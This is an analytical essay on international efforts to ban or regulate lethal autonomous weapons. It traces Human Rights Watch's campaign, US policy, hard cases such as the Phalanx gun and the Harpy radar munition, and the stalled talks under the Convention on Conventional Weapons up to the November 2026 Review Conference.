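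In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memo on AI, issued that January, had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. The hedge was warranted, because months later the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established in the directive. But on 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

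Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human judgment rule into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise them and intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill is more specific than the directive, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that it doesn't detail what human judgment would look like.

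### Three hard cases

Nobody really controls the individual shots of a Phalanx, a gun mounted on ships, but Human Rights Watch classed such guns as automatic and left them out of its proposed ban. A better reason to accept them is that the crew knows roughly what the gun will shoot at, where and for how long. But if that counts as meaningful human control, people can exercise it by setting limits beforehand, without choosing each target.

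**A munition that circles and attacks radars**, such as the Israeli Harpy, also chooses its target within limits set by a person, but those limits are much looser. The longer the munition circles and the larger its search area, the less the person who launched it knows about what it will hit. For example, an enemy crew could park a mobile radar beside a hospital after the launch.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 glossary, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". A homing munition aimed at a radar the operator has already identified can therefore be semi-autonomous, but if the operator sends it to look for any radar of that type, it is autonomous and needs senior review. Meaningful human control has no such dividing line, so states would have to agree on how many square kilometres and how many minutes are too many.

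If a drone loses its radio link after the operator has chosen the target, a person still made the decision to attack, but the operator can no longer call it off. That matters little in the last two seconds of flight, when the drone is much like any guided missile, but a good deal if the drone still has ten minutes to fly and civilians may arrive.

In 2012 the Pentagon required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to prevent them from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators, unless senior officials approved an exception. The 2023 directive omits this rule, but a drone with an autonomous mode now counts as an autonomous weapon and generally needs senior approval anyway. A drone that chooses a new target after losing contact fails the campaign's standard unless its operator had already set extremely tight limits.

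Where an autonomous weapon is used matters at least as much as the weapon itself. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but rejects them for close combat on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, so he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had about as much control as a commander can have, so human control doesn't guarantee the right target. But because a human had made the decision, he could tell his commander at once that it was his.

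### From one ban to prohibitions and regulations

A single ban handles these cases badly. If it is broad it catches the ship's gun, which hardly anyone wants to give up, and if it is narrow it may miss the radar munition. The campaign gradually changed what it asked for. In a 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch, it still called for a ban treaty, but described the weapons to prohibit as those that "do not allow for meaningful human control". By 2021 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic were proposing a treaty with these elements:

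- It would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs.
- States would have a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.
- They could not develop, produce or use weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control.
- They could not develop, produce or use autonomous weapons that target people.
- For all other autonomous weapons, positive obligations would ensure that nobody could use them without meaningful human control.

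The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed similar frameworks. Both wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict or explain, prohibit those that target people, and regulate the rest.

The treaty's regulations now cover the Phalanx, and its supporters no longer have to insist that the weapon is merely "automatic". The treaty also covers the radar munition, though whether states may keep it depends on how they apply the control test. The ban on targeting people is stricter than the control test. It would rule out a sentry gun that fires on people by itself, even if its commander had confined it to a small, closed border zone.

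But the structure is also inconsistent with the equivalence that Goose claimed in 2015, since some weapons that select their own targets would be lawful under conditions. Those conditions would probably include limits on place, time and type of target, which are close to the limits on use that he had opposed. In effect, Human Rights Watch accepted such limits for weapons aimed at objects but insisted on a ban for weapons aimed at people. This seems a sensible compromise, although a weapon aimed at an object such as a radar may still hit people nearby.

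### The September 2026 text

The draft before the GGE in September 2026 had the same basic structure of prohibitions and regulations. Docherty gave Human Rights Watch's response in a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). She named paragraph 36, on human control and judgment, as one of the key elements to keep. The paragraph called for oversight by a responsible chain of command and for limits on the type of target, the time and area of operation, the scale of use and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and it had to be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

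The ship's gun could probably meet these conditions. The radar munition might meet them if states set the limits tightly enough. A drone out of radio contact would have difficulty meeting the last condition, unless "neutralise" includes the drone aborting the attack by itself.

The paragraph combined the campaign's word, "control", with the American one, "judgment". Docherty didn't object to using both, but she wanted "human" linked to each. She also supported the provisions on bias, accountability, and weapons that are predictable and explainable.

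She named two important gaps in the draft. It did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it did not refer to international human rights law, which also applies outside armed conflict, for example to policing. Human Rights Watch was still willing to accept the draft as it stood and leave these changes to the negotiations. The organisation complained about the report that the group then adopted, so some of the wording Docherty defended may not have survived.

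The gap on targeting people is the more serious of the two. Without a prohibition on targeting people, a weapon that selects and kills them by itself could be lawful as long as it met the conditions on control. In 2015 Goose said that meaningful human control was meant to prevent such "good" autonomous weapons.

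## The UN talks, the consensus rule and the landmine treaty as another route

Goose at first thought that the CCW could produce the treaty he wanted, but by December 2021 he was telling governments to look elsewhere.

In November 2013, states agreed to hold an informal expert meeting with a mandate only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. When the meeting opened in May 2014, Human Rights Watch called it "a great day for the CCW" and asked for a formal group that would meet for several weeks and work towards a ban, but states agreed to another informal week.

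Goose was still hopeful at the end of that second meeting, in April 2015. In his speech at the campaign's side event, published by Human Rights Watch, he said that no state had admitted to pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only the United States and Israel had explicitly kept the option open. He was disappointed that Britain and France saw no need for a new law, though both said they would never acquire the weapons. He begged the diplomats, "don't go slow and don't aim low." He wanted a formal GGE to meet for three to four weeks in 2016, followed by negotiations to produce a Protocol VI within one or two years.

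States instead held a third informal week in 2016 and created the GGE at that year's Review Conference. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because member states had not paid their dues. That November, a speaker for Human Rights Watch told the group that "the CCW is failing" and asked when it would stop being a "talk shop or graduate seminar". The published text doesn't name the speaker, so the words may not be Goose's, though its timetable resembles his.

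| Date | What Human Rights Watch asked for | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A formal group with several weeks of meetings | A second informal week, in 2015 |
| April 2015 (Goose) | A formal group meeting for three to four weeks in 2016, and a Protocol VI by about 2018 | A third informal week in 2016, and a formal group from 2017 |
| November 2017 | At least four weeks in 2018, and a ban by the end of 2019 | Two weeks in 2018, and no mandate to negotiate |
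| December 2021 | A mandate to negotiate a treaty | Ten days in 2022 |

Goose believed that the CCW made progress only when states spent three or four weeks on a subject in a single year. But more time would probably not have been enough. The CCW held seven weeks of talks on cluster munitions in 2008 and still failed to agree on a protocol.

### Goose's verdict in 2021

The Review Conference of December 2021 asked the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in UN 2022). In a Human Rights Watch (2021) news release, Goose called the lack of a substantive outcome "a wholly inadequate response" and concluded that "countries need to pursue a different avenue". Human Rights Watch pointed to an independent process like those for landmines and cluster munitions.

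Human Rights Watch mainly blamed four states (India, Israel, Russia and the United States) for the failure to open negotiations, which it said most countries wanted. But its list had only 40 countries that had individually called for new law, including China, which supported a ban only on using the weapons. The majority depends on adding dozens of countries that had supported the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement.

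The United States had proposed spending two years on a code of conduct, and Portugal had proposed a compendium of how existing law applies. Like Goose, Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary measures would pave the way for the weapons. In 2017 its speaker had conceded that declarations and codes might have "useful aspects". A code could do some good alongside a treaty, but governments that opposed a treaty were offering it as a substitute.

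Goose also cited another dispute at the conference, in which Russia and Cuba blocked Ireland's proposal for informal consultations on the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. He said this further showed "the CCW's inability to tackle humanitarian concerns". The example helps his case because Ireland had proposed only that states talk.

The consensus rule later obstructed even routine meetings. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so states met informally. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

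### Why some states object and others stay

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised in the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia has also long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough.

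The point about flexibility is reasonable, since a treaty written around the technology of 2026 could become outdated. But a government can abandon a voluntary rule as quickly as it adopts one. The US government's order in June 2026 to rewrite the Pentagon's directive shows how fast national policy can change. The claim that nobody has shown a need for new law is harder to assess, because it depends on whether one accepts the arguments about accountability and human control.

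Human Rights Watch offered the less charitable explanation that the blocking states were investing heavily in military AI. The two explanations could both be true, since a government may sincerely believe that a weapon will spare civilians and also want the advantage it brings.

Many governments that want a treaty have still preferred to negotiate it in the CCW. In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate there, and a year later more than 70 states supported the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Japan has been more cautious about binding rules, but its government gave the clearest reason for staying in the CCW. It told the UN in a 2024 submission that rules would be effective only if all the countries concerned took part,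 including those with advanced technology. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons.

This is a serious argument for including those states in the treaty, but a weaker one for giving them a veto over the text. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the blinding laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, while the convention has 128. So Russia could let the others adopt a protocol and then stay out. The CCW offers a chance that the military powers will accept a text they helped to write, but negotiating there means a weaker text or none.

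### How the landmine and cluster munition treaties left the CCW

In 1996, after long negotiations, the CCW tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and a core group of mostly small and medium-sized states led the work. Governments took part because they had already accepted the goal. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could decide a disputed point. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines in Korea, and withdrew when the other states refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

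Goose worked on this through the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, whose delegates attended the negotiations as observers.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. States at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006 would not agree to negotiate on them, so Norway announced its own conference. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. Goose was by then a co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the counterpart to the landmine coalition.

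The CCW kept discussing cluster munitions until November 2011, when the United States and other producers supported a weaker protocol that would have permitted many of the weapons. About 50 states objected, and the proposal failed. The consensus rule had for once helped the campaigners, because it let supporters of the stronger treaty stop the CCW from undercutting that treaty.

Both processes needed a host government willing to offend its allies, a deadline, and a group of states that would go ahead without the countries with the largest armies. Each also began with a weapon that governments could identify and that already had thousands of victims. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the killer robots campaign with those on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They concluded that its strategy was unlikely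 to work because the campaign had modelled it on past successes instead of fitting it to this issue. They recommended changing the forum, the arguments and the design of the rules.

Their criticism goes further than Goose's complaint about the CCW. Moving negotiations out of the CCW would remove the veto, but the talks would still lack an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and victims who could testify. The campaign has since shifted from seeking a single ban to seeking prohibitions combined with regulations.

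### Does a ban restrain states that stay outside?

If the military powers never join, a treaty has to influence them indirectly. In a June 2024 speech, Goose argued that a ban restrains states outside it, and the history of landmines up to then gave him good evidence. More than 50 countries had once produced antipersonnel mines, but Landmine Monitor still listed only about a dozen as producers. The legal trade had almost stopped. The United States, which never joined the landmine treaty, had used such mines only once since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002.

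Some of that restraint may have had little to do with the treaty, because armies had come to see the mines as less useful. But in the war in Ukraine, Russia, which has joined neither treaty, has used antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions extensively since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from July 2023 and approved sending antipersonnel mines in November 2024, five months after Goose's speech.

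Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia. The landmine treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

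Most members stayed, so the withdrawals don't prove that stigma is worthless. Stigma seems to hold when a weapon has little use and to weaken when a government expects to need the weapon for survival. That is a problem for a killer robots treaty without Russia or the United States, because armies value autonomy far more than they valued landmines in 1997, and the states that border Russia would have the same reason to leave, or would never join. Such a treaty could still limit exports and production among its members.

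### The General Assembly

*An Agenda for Action*, a November 2022 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, described two alternatives: an independent process like those begun in Ottawa and Oslo, and negotiations under the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote. Assembly negotiations would be open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. The Assembly had used this method for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

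The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A second resolution a year later led to two days of informal talks in New York in May 2025. The most recent vote was on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. There, 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

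These majorities would be more than enough to start negotiations in New York, but states were not voting for that. The October 2026 resolution called on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations. A government can vote for it without deciding whether it would negotiate despite American and Russian opposition.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had worked since 2024 under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, whose ambassador chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. According to the chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.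 The Review Conference then had to decide what to do with it.

There were three main proposals:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year.
- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported.
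- The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters also put support for binding rules at about 100 states, and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Support had grown from the 40 countries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2021 to a clear majority, but under the consensus rule a majority could not decide the outcome.

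The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants states to leave the CCW. Løvold writes that by Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night the states that wanted a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still had the GGE "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

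In the 2021 mandate, states asked the group to elaborate "possible measures", but it must now elaborate an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and how states should implement it. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted final document, the group must agree its report by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can also block a recommendation to adopt one.

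Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, saw the outcome as only two more years of delay.

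Nakamitsu has a point, since states had never told the group to write the instrument itself. But the United States got its ten days a year and kept open the possibility of a non-binding text. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline for a report. Goose had asked for three to four weeks of talks in 2016 alone, and the group will have about four weeks in 2027 and 2028 combined.

Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem must now pursue rules elsewhere, the same conclusion Goose had reached in 2021. The seven states that asked for a protocol within a year would be the obvious core group, and Austria drafted the landmine treaty. But even they made their proposal inside the CCW, and leaving it would mean giving up on American and Russian participation before the 2028 report.
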